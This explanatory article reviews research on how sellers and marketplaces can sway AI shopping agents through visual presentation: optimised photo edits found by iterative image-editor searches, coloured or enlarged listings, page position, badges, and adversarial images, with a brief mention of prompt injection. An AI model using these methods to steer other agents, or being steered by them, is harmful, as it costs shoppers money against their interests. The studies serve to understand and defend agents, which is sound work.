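# Commercial manipulation of AI shopping agents through visual presentation

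## How can a product's appearance influence an AI shopping agent?

An AI shopping agent is software built on an AI model that searches for, compares or buys products for a person. That person is the agent's principal, the term in law and economics for someone who delegates a task to another party that should serve their interests. Many of these agents run on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and respond with text or actions, so an agent can view an online shop as a picture on a screen, roughly as a person does. Sellers and marketplaces choose the photo, the lighting, the background colour and the size of the box around a product, none of which changes the product delivered. If these choices affect what the agent chooses, whoever controls the picture has some control over what the principal buys. Columbia Business School, describing experiments by two of its professors,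 raises the prospect that sellers will tailor layout and visual presentation to agents, much as marketers once tailored web pages to search engines.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent for "a waterproof watch under $80". The agent opens an online shop, searches and gets a page of results. Commercial agents differ in what they do next, but researchers have published how their test agents work, which gives a fair idea of the process.

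The software around the model takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to the model with the request. One screenshot rarely covers the whole page. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a window of 1,280 by 1,200 pixels and let them scroll up or down 600 pixels at a time. An agent would need eight scrolls to see all of a results page 6,000 pixels long. If it finds something acceptable earlier, it may stop and never see a better product near the bottom.

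A vision-language model typically cuts a screenshot into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and processes those numbers together with the words of the user's request. The price, star rating, product photo and background colour all enter the model this way. No separate step marks which of these are facts about the product and which are decoration, so the model has to rely on its training to tell them apart.

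The agent then compares the watches on the page, perhaps twenty of them, that meet the request's only two conditions, water resistance and a ceiling price. The shopper has not mentioned size, strap or brand, so the agent relies on some idea of what a good watch is. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) deliberately left the shopper's preferences open. Their standard instructions told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should pick what would suit a typical person. One would expect appearance to matter more when a request leaves more open.

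Yu and colleagues' agents choose a product by outputting a pair of pixel coordinates, and a trial counts as a choice of the watch if that point falls inside the watch's listing. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the agent adds a product to the cart directly from a grid of eight listings. A real shop usually adds a product page with more photos, a choice of colours and perhaps an extended warranty offer, all of which the agent has to read.

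Payment is the last step. With ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in card with its own number and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number. These steps protect the user against theft and unintended purchases. They do much less to prevent a poor choice, because the agent has already chosen a watch by then. Unless the agent also reports its comparison, the user would have to repeat the search to learn which watches it passed over.

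### Screenshots, page code and product data

The walk-through assumed an agent that works from screenshots. Agents can also read the page's code or structured product data, but a change in a product's appearance can influence them only through screenshots and photos.

Page code here means either the HTML from which a browser draws the page or the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, buttons, links and image descriptions that browsers build for screen readers. Yu and colleagues note that agents working from this text can plan precisely but cannot see the rendered page. In their experiment, they changed only a page's style rules (CSS), which control colour, size and placement, and left the HTML content alone. Turning one listing orange makes it stand out in a screenshot, but an agent reading the text gets the same names and prices as before. The colour code, `#ff9800`, may appear somewhere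 in the raw file, but seven characters among many thousands are much less noticeable than an orange block beside a row of white ones.

Structured product data lets an agent compare products without seeing a page's photos or colours. The shop supplies its facts as machine-readable fields, for instance `{"name": "Diver 40", "price": 74.99, "water_resistance_m": 100, "rating": 4.4}`. A photo can still influence the agent if the record links to one and the agent opens it. Order matters too. Allouah and colleagues found that position still swayed choices when agents received only a ranked list of data with no images. Text also has weaknesses unrelated to appearance, such as prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to the agent in a page's text or code.

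Commercial agents combine several ways of getting information. OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent uses text browsing, visual browsing and direct connections to other software, all working on shared information, according to Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with the team behind it. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports, based on an outside inspection of the agent's code, that Meta's Muse finds products either by browsing the web, which is slow and fragile but works almost anywhere, or by pulling exact records from the catalogue of Shopify, whose software runs many online stores. An agent that uses a browser does not necessarily look at pictures, since a browser also exposes the page's code. Shared standards for agent shopping have spread slowly. In a May 2026 count cited by PPC Land, 26 of more than three million public websites scanned carried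 the files for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard Google introduced that January. Where a shop offers no data connection, the agent has to open the website.

### How looks enter the choice

The same agent can pick different watches from the same page on different runs, because models usually generate answers with some randomness. Researchers therefore measure choice probability, the share of repeated trials in which an agent selects a given option. Yu and colleagues ran each version of a page 50 times.

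Allouah and colleagues describe these probabilities with a conditional logit, a standard model in the economics of consumer choice. Each product $j$ gets a score $U_j$, and the probability that the agent picks it is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},$$

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. Price, rating and number of reviews raise or lower the score. So do the product's place in the grid and badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". A constant for each product absorbs everything else about it, the photo included.

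When an agent of this kind chooses among eight identical watches, each has a 12.5% probability of being chosen. If a brighter photo added 0.5 to one watch's score (an invented figure), that watch's probability would rise to about 19% and each of the others would fall to 11.6%. Its sales to such agents would rise by about half, even though the watch itself is no better.

The constant combines the effects of the photo and the product, so measuring the photo's effect requires changing the photo while keeping everything else fixed. Such a change is a presentation edit, a visible change to a product's picture or its place on a page that leaves the product itself unchanged. Many presentation edits work by raising saliency, which is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings through colour, contrast or size. A position effect is a change in choice probability caused only by where an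 option appears. On a real marketplace, the top result may be there for good reason, so favouring it can be reasonable. Allouah and colleagues therefore shuffled positions at random, so that a product's place carried no information about its quality.

### Who controls what the agent sees

Besides the principal, four parties are involved in the purchase. The agent provider is the company that builds and runs the agent. The seller offers the watch. The marketplace runs the site where many sellers compete, and the advertiser, often one of those sellers, pays the marketplace for prominent placement. A brand with its own online shop is both seller and marketplace, and controls nearly everything on the page.

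| What the agent sees | Who usually decides |
|---|---|
| Product photo, title and description | Seller, within the marketplace's rules |
| Order of results, size and colour of each listing | Marketplace |
| "Sponsored" label and the slot that goes with it | Advertiser pays, marketplace places and labels |
| "Overall Pick" badge | Marketplace |
| "Only 3 remaining" notice | Marketplace, often from the seller's stock figures |
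| Screenshot size, scrolling, choice of pictures or data | Agent provider |

The split matters because a seller on a large marketplace can improve its own photo but cannot make its listing orange or move it to the top row without paying. The marketplace can change both the color and the position of any listing.

A shop may also be able to tell that its visitor is software. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request, so any site that checks can identify it. Honest shops can use the signature to admit real customers' agents, but in principle a shop could also use it to show agents a different page from the one people see. Other agents are harder to identify. PPC Land quotes a commerce writer's complaint that an agent typing card details into a form looks just like the spam bots that merchants have fought for years.

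Agent providers have their own commercial interests. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. Meta earns most of its money from advertising but has said that it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems.

### Truthful edits, deceptive pages and adversarial images

Researchers have studied several ways to influence an agent's choice. These methods differ in how deceptive they are and in whether a person looking at the page would notice them.

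A truthful presentation edit shows the real product more favorably without putting anything false on the page. For example, a seller might light a watch well and clear the background, or the marketplace might enlarge its listing. Human shoppers see the same picture as the agent.

Deceptive page design uses dark patterns, which are interface features that trick or pressure users into actions that benefit the designer. The watch page might show a countdown that restarts on every visit, or a warranty box that is already ticked. A photo of the watch under water is also deceptive if its maker rates it only against splashes, because the photo falsely implies that the watch can be submerged. People can see all of these tactics, though they often miss them.

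An adversarial image has small, computed pixel changes that make a model misread it while people see nothing odd. For example, an attacker might start with an ordinary photo of a cheap watch and use software to adjust its pixels, checking after each round whether the model's reading is closer to that of a more expensive watch. Unlike improving the lighting in a photo, this takes technical skill and some access to the target model or a similar one.

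Manipulation here means steering an agent against its principal's interests. An adversarial image that makes an agent mistake one watch for another clearly fits this definition. A truthful edit may or may not, since a clearer photo can help an agent find the right product. Whether it does depends largely on the buyer's loss, which is the value to the principal of the best available option minus the value of the one the agent chose. If two watches both cost $75, and the principal would value the swim-proof one at $100 and the splash-proof one at $70, the loss from choosing the splash-proof watch is $30. Steering also implies intent. A marketplace that laid out its page years before agents existed may mislead them without manipulating them, but the case looks different once it learns which slot agents favour and sells that slot to the maker of the worse watch.

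### Agents in use in late 2026

OpenAI's current shopping agents are its Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT. According to Riley's report on their September launch, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), they work in the background on their own cloud computers.

Each Dot runs on a remote machine and keeps going when the user closes the app. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, when US Plus users also got Wallet. OpenAI had earlier tried selling inside ChatGPT with Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, but soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

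Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, for adults in the United States on September 8, and it had reached the UK by late November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can open a browser and fill out forms by itself. Google's Chrome has an "auto browse" feature that fills in forms and books travel, and Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes a shopping agent that Amazon took action against in late 2025.

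Neither Dots nor Muse pays without asking. Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, and Muse needs separate approval each time, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). PPC Land reports that Muse browses by default and stops only at actions that are hard to undo, because Meta's designers feared that a prompt at every step would train people to approve everything. That reason is sensible, but it leaves the agent unsupervised while it searches and compares products, which is when their appearance can sway it.

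AI shopping agents still face many obstacles. Amazon blocks outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. In September, PYMNTS tested Muse on three simple errands for *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*. The agent struggled with all of them, mostly because they required logins and permissions. Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

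Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely to agents, within limits they set on spending, product categories or time periods. An $80 limit would stop the agent from buying a $200 watch, but not from buying a poor watch at $78 when a better one cost $60.

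## Do better product photos change what agents choose?

Yes, at least when an agent has little to go on except the photos. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) used an AI image editor to restage photos of products, hotels, houses and job candidates, then asked nine vision-language models to choose between pairs of pictures. A single edit, made from a short request for a more appealing picture, raised the probability of being chosen by about 0.2 to 0.4. Many rounds of trial and error often added another 0.1 to 0.3. People shown the same kinds of pairs also tended to prefer the edited pictures. The implications for shoppers are less clear, because some edits changed much more than the lighting.

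### Setting up a fair comparison

The researchers began with 100 images for each of the four tasks. The product photos came from a public collection of Amazon listings and covered 20 categories. The houses all had similar prices, and the job candidates were computer-generated people. Before any testing, the team ran every picture through Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to enlarge it and make it square. The "original" pictures had therefore also passed through the editor once, which makes it less likely that the editor's finish alone explains the results.

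Each picture then had three versions: the original, a plain edit and an optimised edit. For the plain edit, the editor was told to "make this product more appealing to shoppers" while leaving the product itself unchanged. The paper calls this a zero-shot edit because it involves no trial and error. The optimised edit came from a search for the edits that win most often.

In each trial, a model received two pictures and a one-line role. For products, the role was a shopping agent deciding which of the two to recommend to a user. The model received no prices, star ratings or descriptions.

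The two pictures always showed different items, so an edited photo of a backpack could be paired with another backpack's original photo, but never with its own. This is closer to a real shop, where an agent chooses between rival products, but one backpack may be better than the other. Comparing many pairs addresses this problem, because every backpack appears in all three versions and good and bad backpacks are therefore spread evenly across them. A consistent advantage for the edited versions then has to come from the editing.

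Details unrelated to the products also affect what models choose. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) put letter labels on the products in pictures of store shelves and found that the label A could raise a product's odds of selection by up to 8.8 times. To keep picture order from deciding the result, Cherep and colleagues showed each pair twice, the second time in reverse, and set the pair aside if the model changed its answer.

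That rule removes the order effect, but it also makes the remaining preferences look stronger, because the pairs it drops are mostly close calls. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a model picks the edited picture in both orders for 60, picks the original in both orders for 20, and switches when the order changes for the other 20. Leaving out the switches gives the edited picture a win rate of 75%. Counting each switch as half a win for each picture gives 70%. These figures are invented, but the rule inflates the real win rates too.

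### Choice as a hidden utility

To compare edits of different strengths, Cherep and colleagues assume that each picture has a utility $U$ for the model. Nobody can observe this number directly, but it can be estimated from choices. The probability that the model picks picture $a$ over picture $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\sigma\big(U(a)-U(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is the conditional logit from the watch example with only two options. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so if they are equal, each picture wins half the time.

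Suppose an edited photo beats its rivals 75% of the time. Its odds are then 3 to 1, and solving $\sigma(x)=0.75$ gives $x=\ln 3$, a utility gap of about 1.1. A second improvement of the same size would triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, a 90% win rate. The first improvement added 25 percentage points and the second only 15, so a smaller gain late in the search does not necessarily mean a weaker edit.

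The formula also gives a rough estimate for pages with more products. If one of eight otherwise equal watches had a photo that added 1.1 to its utility, the agent would choose it 30% of the time instead of 12.5%. This assumes that utilities measured in pairs also apply to a page of eight, which the experiment did not test.

"Utility" only summarizes what the model picks, so a picture can have a high $U$ for the agent even when the watch it shows is a poor buy for the person the agent is shopping for.

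### Searching for the winning edit

The editor takes a picture and a written instruction, so the search works by rewriting the instruction. One model proposes a change, such as moving a backpack from a white background to a mountain trail, and the editor makes it. A judge model then compares the new picture with the current best and explains what the worse one lacked. The search keeps the better picture and uses the judge's comments in the next proposal. It stops after 10 to 30 rounds.

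The researchers tried three variants:

- **VisualFeedbackDescent** follows this loop closely. It keeps one best picture and tests one challenger at a time, and it gives up after several challengers in a row have failed.
- **Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO)**, the team's own method, keeps two pictures in competition. Three judges with slightly different instructions vote between them, and several new candidates compete to replace the loser. The search ends when the votes are nearly even.
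- **VisualTextGrad** holds no contest between pictures. A critic model comments on the current edit and the instruction changes accordingly, whether or not the new picture is any better.

When the models chose between the methods' finished pictures, seven of the nine chose CVPO's most often. Qwen-VL, an open model from China, chose CVPO's pictures 77% of the time, VisualFeedbackDescent's 60% and VisualTextGrad's 13%. Anthropic's two Claude models chose VisualFeedbackDescent's slightly more often than CVPO's, though the difference was statistically significant only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model chose VisualTextGrad's pictures least often, probably because the method never checks whether a change helped.

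CVPO needed 17.4 rounds on average and VisualFeedbackDescent needed 24.9, but fewer rounds do not make CVPO cheaper, because it generates more images per round. The whole project took more than 1.8 million requests to AI models and over 125,000 generated images. A seller who only wants the plain edit needs one request per photo.

### How far the choices moved

The table shows how often each model chose each version in the CVPO experiments, averaged over all four tasks.

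| Model | Original | Plain edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 235B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

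Each figure is an average over contests with the other two versions, so 0.5 is neutral and each row adds up to roughly 1.5. The plain edit's 0.57 for Qwen-VL looks modest only because half of its contests were against optimised pictures. Fitting the utility formula to that row shows the effect more clearly, putting the plain edit a little over 1 unit of utility above the original and the optimised version about 1.5 above it. These gaps correspond to win rates against originals of roughly 74% and 82%. For GPT-5.2, the least affected model in the table, the same calculation gives about 66% and 72%.

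Optimised pictures had a clear effect on all nine models, with the gap between original and optimised pictures ranging from 0.35 for GPT-5.2 to 0.51 for Qwen-VL. Newer models may be somewhat less affected, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a smaller gap than its older GPT-4o, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. Cherep and colleagues first posted their results in February 2026, and several of the companies whose models they tested have released newer ones since.

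Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in every search, but the edits also worked on all the other models. They shifted the choices of Qwen-VL and GPT-4o even more than those of Gemini 3 Flash. A seller can therefore tune a photo against one cheap model, without knowing which model a customer's agent runs on, and expect much of the benefit to carry over.

For products alone, the effect seems to be towards the lower end of the range. In a follow-up with product photos that had not been used in the search, the models chose originals 35.9% of the time and plain edits 55.9%, a gain of 20 percentage points, which is still large for a request that takes a few seconds to type.

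### What the winning photos had in common

Cherep and colleagues asked a model to describe how each optimised version differed from its original. Software then grouped similar descriptions. A language model summarised each group, then summarised the summaries, until a short list of themes remained for each task.

CVPO's list had five themes for products. The most familiar was replacing a plain background with a lifestyle setting such as a kitchen, a garden or a city street. These settings often included props such as plants, textiles, laptops and copper cookware. Some edits added sunset light, long shadows, sparkles or a starry sky. Others added people, for example a hand holding the product or someone cooking with it. The last theme was showing the product open. For example, a closed wallet became an open one with cash, an ID and credit cards inside.

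The other two methods produced similar lists, which suggests that the themes reflect something stable in the models' choices, although all the searches used the same editor and relied on Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the changes are ones a commercial photographer would suggest. Because many of the originals showed a product alone on a plain background, much of the measured effect may come from turning a catalogue shot into an advertisement. A seller who already uses lifestyle photos would probably gain less.

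Cherep and colleagues tested whether the themes CVPO found in winning photos had made them win. They put the themes directly into the editing instruction and made one new edit per picture, with no search. If the themes caused the wins, these "distilled" edits should beat plain edits made without any list. They did for hotels and houses, where they came closer to the performance of the optimised pictures. For job candidates, they did slightly better than the optimised pictures. For products, they won less often than plain edits.

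Cherep and colleagues suspected that products are too varied for one list of themes to suit them all. Showing the inside may help sell a wallet, but it makes little sense for a bed. They repeated the test on new product photos, with a separate list for each category, and the distilled edits reached 59.2%, against 55.9% for plain ones. They regard this as strong support for their explanation. The distilled edits no longer did worse than plain ones, but their advantage is small and not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.1), so the themes still have not been shown to add anything to a plain request for a more appealing photo.

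The list of tricks for products does not capture what works, so telling agents to ignore a fixed list may not protect them well. This gap hardly matters to sellers, because image editors can already make products look attractive in ways the models respond to.

### People leaned the same way

Cherep and colleagues also ran three online studies with 154 people in total. In the first, 64 participants made 30 choices each between original, plainly edited and optimised pictures. They chose originals 29% to 30% of the time, plain edits 56% to 62% and optimised pictures 61.5% to 68.4%, depending on the search method. The models' figures are in a similar range.

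Those averages cover all four tasks, and optimising the images changed people's choices least in the product task. With CVPO, participants chose original product photos 38% of the time and optimised ones 60%. For job candidates, the figures were 19% and 72%. With VisualTextGrad, the difference between original and optimised product photos was not statistically significant. The pooled human result therefore overstates the effect on people's product choices.

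In the second study, 50 people compared the finished pictures from the three search methods and had no clear favourite. CVPO's pictures won 52% of the time, VisualTextGrad's 51% and VisualFeedbackDescent's 48%. But the models had rejected VisualTextGrad's pictures by a wide margin. The more effective searches may therefore have found some changes that appeal far more to models than to people, although a study this small could easily miss a modest human preference. The third study, with 40 people, tested image normalisation, which edits competing pictures to a common style, and found that it narrowed the gap for people too.

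Although models and people both favour lifestyle photos, they may respond differently to other visual cues. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) repeated six well-known marketing experiments with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, playing consumers. Both models could see the cues, such as whether a logo was round or angular, or how saturated a photo's colours were, but no version of the test reproduced more than two of the six human effects. People associate a round logo with comfort, but in one case a model rated the product with the angular logo as more comfortable. The models gave ratings rather than making purchases, but the results are a good reason not to predict an agent's choices from findings about human consumers.

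### Did the product stay the same?

The experiment measures the effect of presentation only if the edits leave the product unchanged. Otherwise, the search could succeed by replacing a cheap bag with a nicer one. *Visual Persuasion* therefore restricts the search to a set $\mathcal{C}(x_0)$ of pictures that show the same product as the original picture $x_0$.

In practice, the team mostly relied on telling the editor to keep the product unchanged. They then had human raters match originals to CVPO's final versions in sets of ten. Two raters saw each of the 400 pairs, and both got the match wrong for only 11. Ten of those pairs showed job candidates, and the other showed a steel frying pan that looked very similar to another in the collection.

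This is good evidence that the products remained recognisable, but not that they were unchanged. A rater can match a green backpack to its original even if the edited one has a sturdier zip, a cleaner logo or a different weave. The themes suggest that such changes occurred, since VisualFeedbackDescent's list for products included added promotional text, logos and "material changes".

Independent tests of the editor support this. *ProductConsistency* (Khanna, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tested several image editors on 174 pictures of packaged and branded products, with five requests for an advertising scene per picture. Nano Banana was among the editors that altered product shapes, colours or logos, or garbled and invented text on labels. Its text errors came to slightly more than one whole word per picture, on products carrying between 5 and 12 words. Flux.1 Kontext made about an eighth as many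 text errors, so using a different editor would have reduced this part of the problem.

Automatic checks don't easily solve this problem either. Khanna and colleagues trained an editor with a reward for keeping the product area visually similar to the original, but it learned to score well by largely copying the input picture instead of making the requested scene.

Random damage to a label would probably make a product less attractive, so it would not by itself explain why edited photos win. But the search keeps whichever edits the judge picks, so an accidental change that makes a watch look heavier or better finished is more likely to survive than one that makes it look poorly made. A single plain edit is not selected this way, so its gain is more certain to come purely from presentation than the extra gain from optimisation.

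### Could the agents have been right?

Cherep and colleagues concede that some edits added attributes or minor amenities that might be rational reasons to prefer an option. In their summary for general readers, published with *Visual Persuasion* at the machine learning conference ICML, they are less careful and describe a system that changes the styling of an image but never the object itself.

The concession matters most outside shopping. The themes for houses include swimming pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, and those for hotels include fireplaces and better furniture. If an agent assumes the photos are accurate, it is sensible to choose the house with a pool for a buyer who wants one, even though the pool does not exist. The results for these tasks therefore combine responses to style with reasonable responses to false information, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

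Products have this problem too, but less of it. An open wallet shows how many cards it holds, which is useful and may be accurate. A hand beside a speaker indicates its size. A laptop next to a backpack suggests that the laptop fits inside, but the agent is relying on the editor's guess. Sparkles and starry skies give a buyer no information about the product. Cherep and colleagues did not test each theme separately, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from decoration and how much from useful details such as card slots.

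Agents may also have some reason to favour polished photos. Good photos used to cost money, and sellers who paid for them may have been more likely to care about the product as well. Models could have learned that connection from web pages, and when an agent has only two photos to compare, using it might work better than choosing at random. But once any seller can get the same look by typing one sentence, without paying for photography, a polished photo is very weak evidence of the product's quality.

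So the objection shows that not every extra choice can be treated as a mistake, but it offers shoppers little reassurance. Every item appeared in all three versions, and the models systematically favoured the edited ones even though the real product was the same. The seller gains a sale without improving the product, whether the agent is swayed by the sunset or by a feature that an editor invented. The remedies differ, because an agent can learn to ignore sunsets but has to check invented features against another source.

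A bigger limitation is that the models were given no price, description or stated need, so they had to choose based on the picture. The experiment shows which way a better photo shifts an agent's choice, but not whether that effect would outweigh a $10 price difference or half a star in the ratings. It also cannot measure how much the buyer loses, because nobody established which product in a pair was the better buy.

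Kim and colleagues' shelf tests suggest that agents are less likely to make mistakes when a request is specific. The newer models they tested, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the product that met the shopper's stated need. A photo probably affects the choice more when the request is open, like the one for a waterproof watch under $80, which many products meet.

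## Do colour, size and position on the page change what agents choose?

Two controlled studies found that appearance affects agents' choices even on results pages that also show prices, ratings and descriptions. Position had the largest effects. One OpenAI agent chose an item in 36% of runs when it came first on the page and in under 1% when it came last. Agents also tended to choose items more often when they had coloured backgrounds or bigger boxes, while changes to the photo's sharpness had no consistent effect. Marketplaces, rather than sellers, control most of the features that affected choices.

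### Restyling a single listing

Yu and colleagues saved one page from each of five websites: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, San Francisco hotels on Booking, hotels near Yellowstone on Expedia and news stories on NPR. They took the first item on each page as the target and made 48 versions of it, each with one change to its appearance or position. They changed its background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, sharpness, rank or card size (the card is the box that holds a listing's photo and text), or moved it to another part of the page, such as a sidebar.

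One study tested OpenAI's commercial computer-use agent and three small open models, UI-TARS 7B, GLM-4.1V-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each agent had to find the "BEST" laptop, hotel or other item on the page.

The main measure is the target click rate, the share of runs in which the agent clicked the target. The target mention rate is the share in which the agent's written reasoning mentioned the target, according to another language model that read it. Yu and colleagues treat a mention as a sign that the agent noticed the item. These are some of the OpenAI agent's averages across the sites:

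| Version of the target | Clicked | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Orange background | 49.6% | 66.8% |
| Larger text (22 pixels) | 44.0% | 73.0% |
| Original, first on the page | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Photo slightly blurred | 23.3% | 58.8% |
| Moved to the page header | 19.0% | 40.0% |
| Whole card slightly blurred | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| Moved to a sidebar | 5.5% | 45.0% |
| Last in the list | 0.8% | 14.8% |

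### Colour and size

Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the agents and sites. An orange background raised the OpenAI agent's click rate by 13 points, equivalent to about 0.54 units of utility.

The effect of colour varied by agent. A green background raised GLM's click rate from 28% to 77%, but one shade of purple cut it to 6%. The same purple raised the OpenAI agent's rate to 44.5%. Orange worked more consistently, raising click rates for GLM, Qwen and the OpenAI agent, and it had the strongest statistical support of the seven main colours.

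Enlarging a card to 120% or 150% of its normal size did not significantly change click rates compared with the original card (p ≈ 0.12 and 0.08). Click rates at those sizes were 12 and 20 points higher, respectively, than with a card shrunk to 80%. Qwen's click rate, however, rose from 32% to 68% with the largest card.

A bigger card can also win clicks without looking more attractive. It pushes competing products down the page, perhaps out of the first screenshot, which is a real advantage for the seller. But it also catches more badly aimed clicks, which would inflate the measured effect because a click counts if it lands anywhere inside the target's box.

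Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to attention: the agent notices a bright or large item more, so it picks it more. Some results fit this explanation. A dark blue background raised the OpenAI agent's mentions from 65% to 79% and its clicks from 36% to 47%. However, an orange background raised clicks slightly more than dark blue did, but raised mentions by only two points.

GLM's results are even harder to explain this way. It clicked the green version in 77% of runs but mentioned it in its reasoning in only 40%, so in at least 37% of runs it clicked an item it had not mentioned. Colour may have influenced where GLM clicked more than which items it considered. The mention rate is an imperfect measure of attention, because every agent had to start by listing the items on screen, and some omissions may only show that a small model followed instructions badly.

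### What blurring shows about text

Blurring only the photo leaves the title, price and rating readable, while blurring the whole card makes them hard to read. If agents chose mainly by the picture, both changes should affect their choices to a similar degree.

Blurring the whole product card cut the OpenAI agent's click rate from 36% to 6% at the lightest strength and to 2% at the heaviest. Blurring only the photo had no consistent effect across agents and sites, even at twice the heaviest strength used on whole cards. This suggests that the agents relied mostly on text and could often choose without a clear photo.

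The exceptions came with the slightest photo blur, which took Qwen from 32% to 6% and the OpenAI agent from 36% to 23%. Heavier blur seems to have had a smaller effect on the OpenAI agent, which is odd if sharpness was the cause, so part of the 13-point drop may be chance.

Sharpening photos, or slightly raising their contrast and saturation, brought no consistent gain either. These edits are much weaker than the restaging that Cherep and colleagues tested on models that were given no text. Restaged photos might still help on a full page, but probably less than when a model chooses between only two pictures.

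The effects of typeface and text colour have no consistent direction, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that they are minor is not quite accurate. Arial doubled GLM's click rate from 28% to 56% but cut Qwen's from 32% to 10%, and averaging hides both changes. Larger text had a more consistent effect, and the difference from the original was statistically significant at 22 and 24 pixels. But with 48 versions, two or three would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

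### Why a bad position loses sales

The mention rates suggest that items in a sidebar and items in last place get fewer clicks for different reasons. The OpenAI agent mentioned the last item in only 15% of runs, so it usually chose something else before reaching that item or considering it. It mentioned the sidebar item in 45% of runs but clicked it in 5.5%, so in many runs it noticed the item but didn't choose it, perhaps because websites often use sidebars for advertising. GLM mentioned the target in 92% of runs when it was in the page header but clicked it in only 14%.

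Moving an item from the top of a list to the middle could be enough to lose all its sales. On the Booking page, UI-TARS chose the first hotel in 18% of runs, but never chose the same hotel when it was in the middle.

The drop for last place has strong statistical support (p ≈ 0.0003). All four agents had low average click rates in the sidebar, but that result is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.28). Some changes did not fit every site, which may have left too few comparisons for a clear result.

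All the colour tests used an item that was already listed first, so they do not show whether an orange background could get agents to choose a listing near the bottom. The colour cannot help if the agent stops scrolling before the listing appears.

### Shuffling a mock shop

Allouah and colleagues tested agents in their own mock shop, ACES, which shows all eight products in one screenshot, in two rows of four, so the agents don't need to scroll. The products came from eight categories, including fitness watches, staplers, toilet paper and washing machines.

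For every trial, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied each one's price, rating and number of reviews. They also assigned badges at random, giving one to four products a "Sponsored" tag, one an "Overall Pick" tag, and one a notice that only a few remained. Any consistent preference for a slot or badge was therefore caused by the slot or badge itself.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nearly 4,000 choices per model. The first three rows below show how often each model would choose a slot if all eight products were identical, based on the estimated position effects. An even split would give every slot 12.5%. The last two rows show how a badge changes a product's chance of being chosen if that chance starts at 10%.

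| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left slot | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Best slot | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top left) | 20% (top row, third) |
| Worst slot | 3% (bottom left) | 4% (bottom row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |
| "Sponsored" added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred the top row, but the best position within it varied by model. The top-left corner was a very good position with GPT-4.1 and a slightly worse than average one with Claude.

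The models discounted advertising and trusted the marketplace's endorsement, which is sensible if badges give accurate information about products. The badges in the experiment did not, but "Overall Pick" still quadrupled Gemini's probability of choosing a product. A marketplace that awarded the badge for its own benefit could expect a similar response. The scarcity notice had little effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose a product.

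### What a position is worth in dollars

Allouah and colleagues also express these effects as prices. In their model, a product's score contains the term $\beta_p \ln(\text{price})$, where $\beta_p$ is negative because agents prefer cheaper products. Suppose a better position adds $\Delta U$ to the score. The seller can then multiply the price by

$$\lambda = e^{\Delta U/|\beta_p|}$$

before the score falls back to where it started. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 and $\beta_p$ is −1.623, so $\lambda$ is about 2.13. Claude would be as likely to choose an $85 watch in the top row as the same watch at $40 directly below it. For GPT-4.1 the top row is worth a 91% higher price, and for Gemini only 17%.

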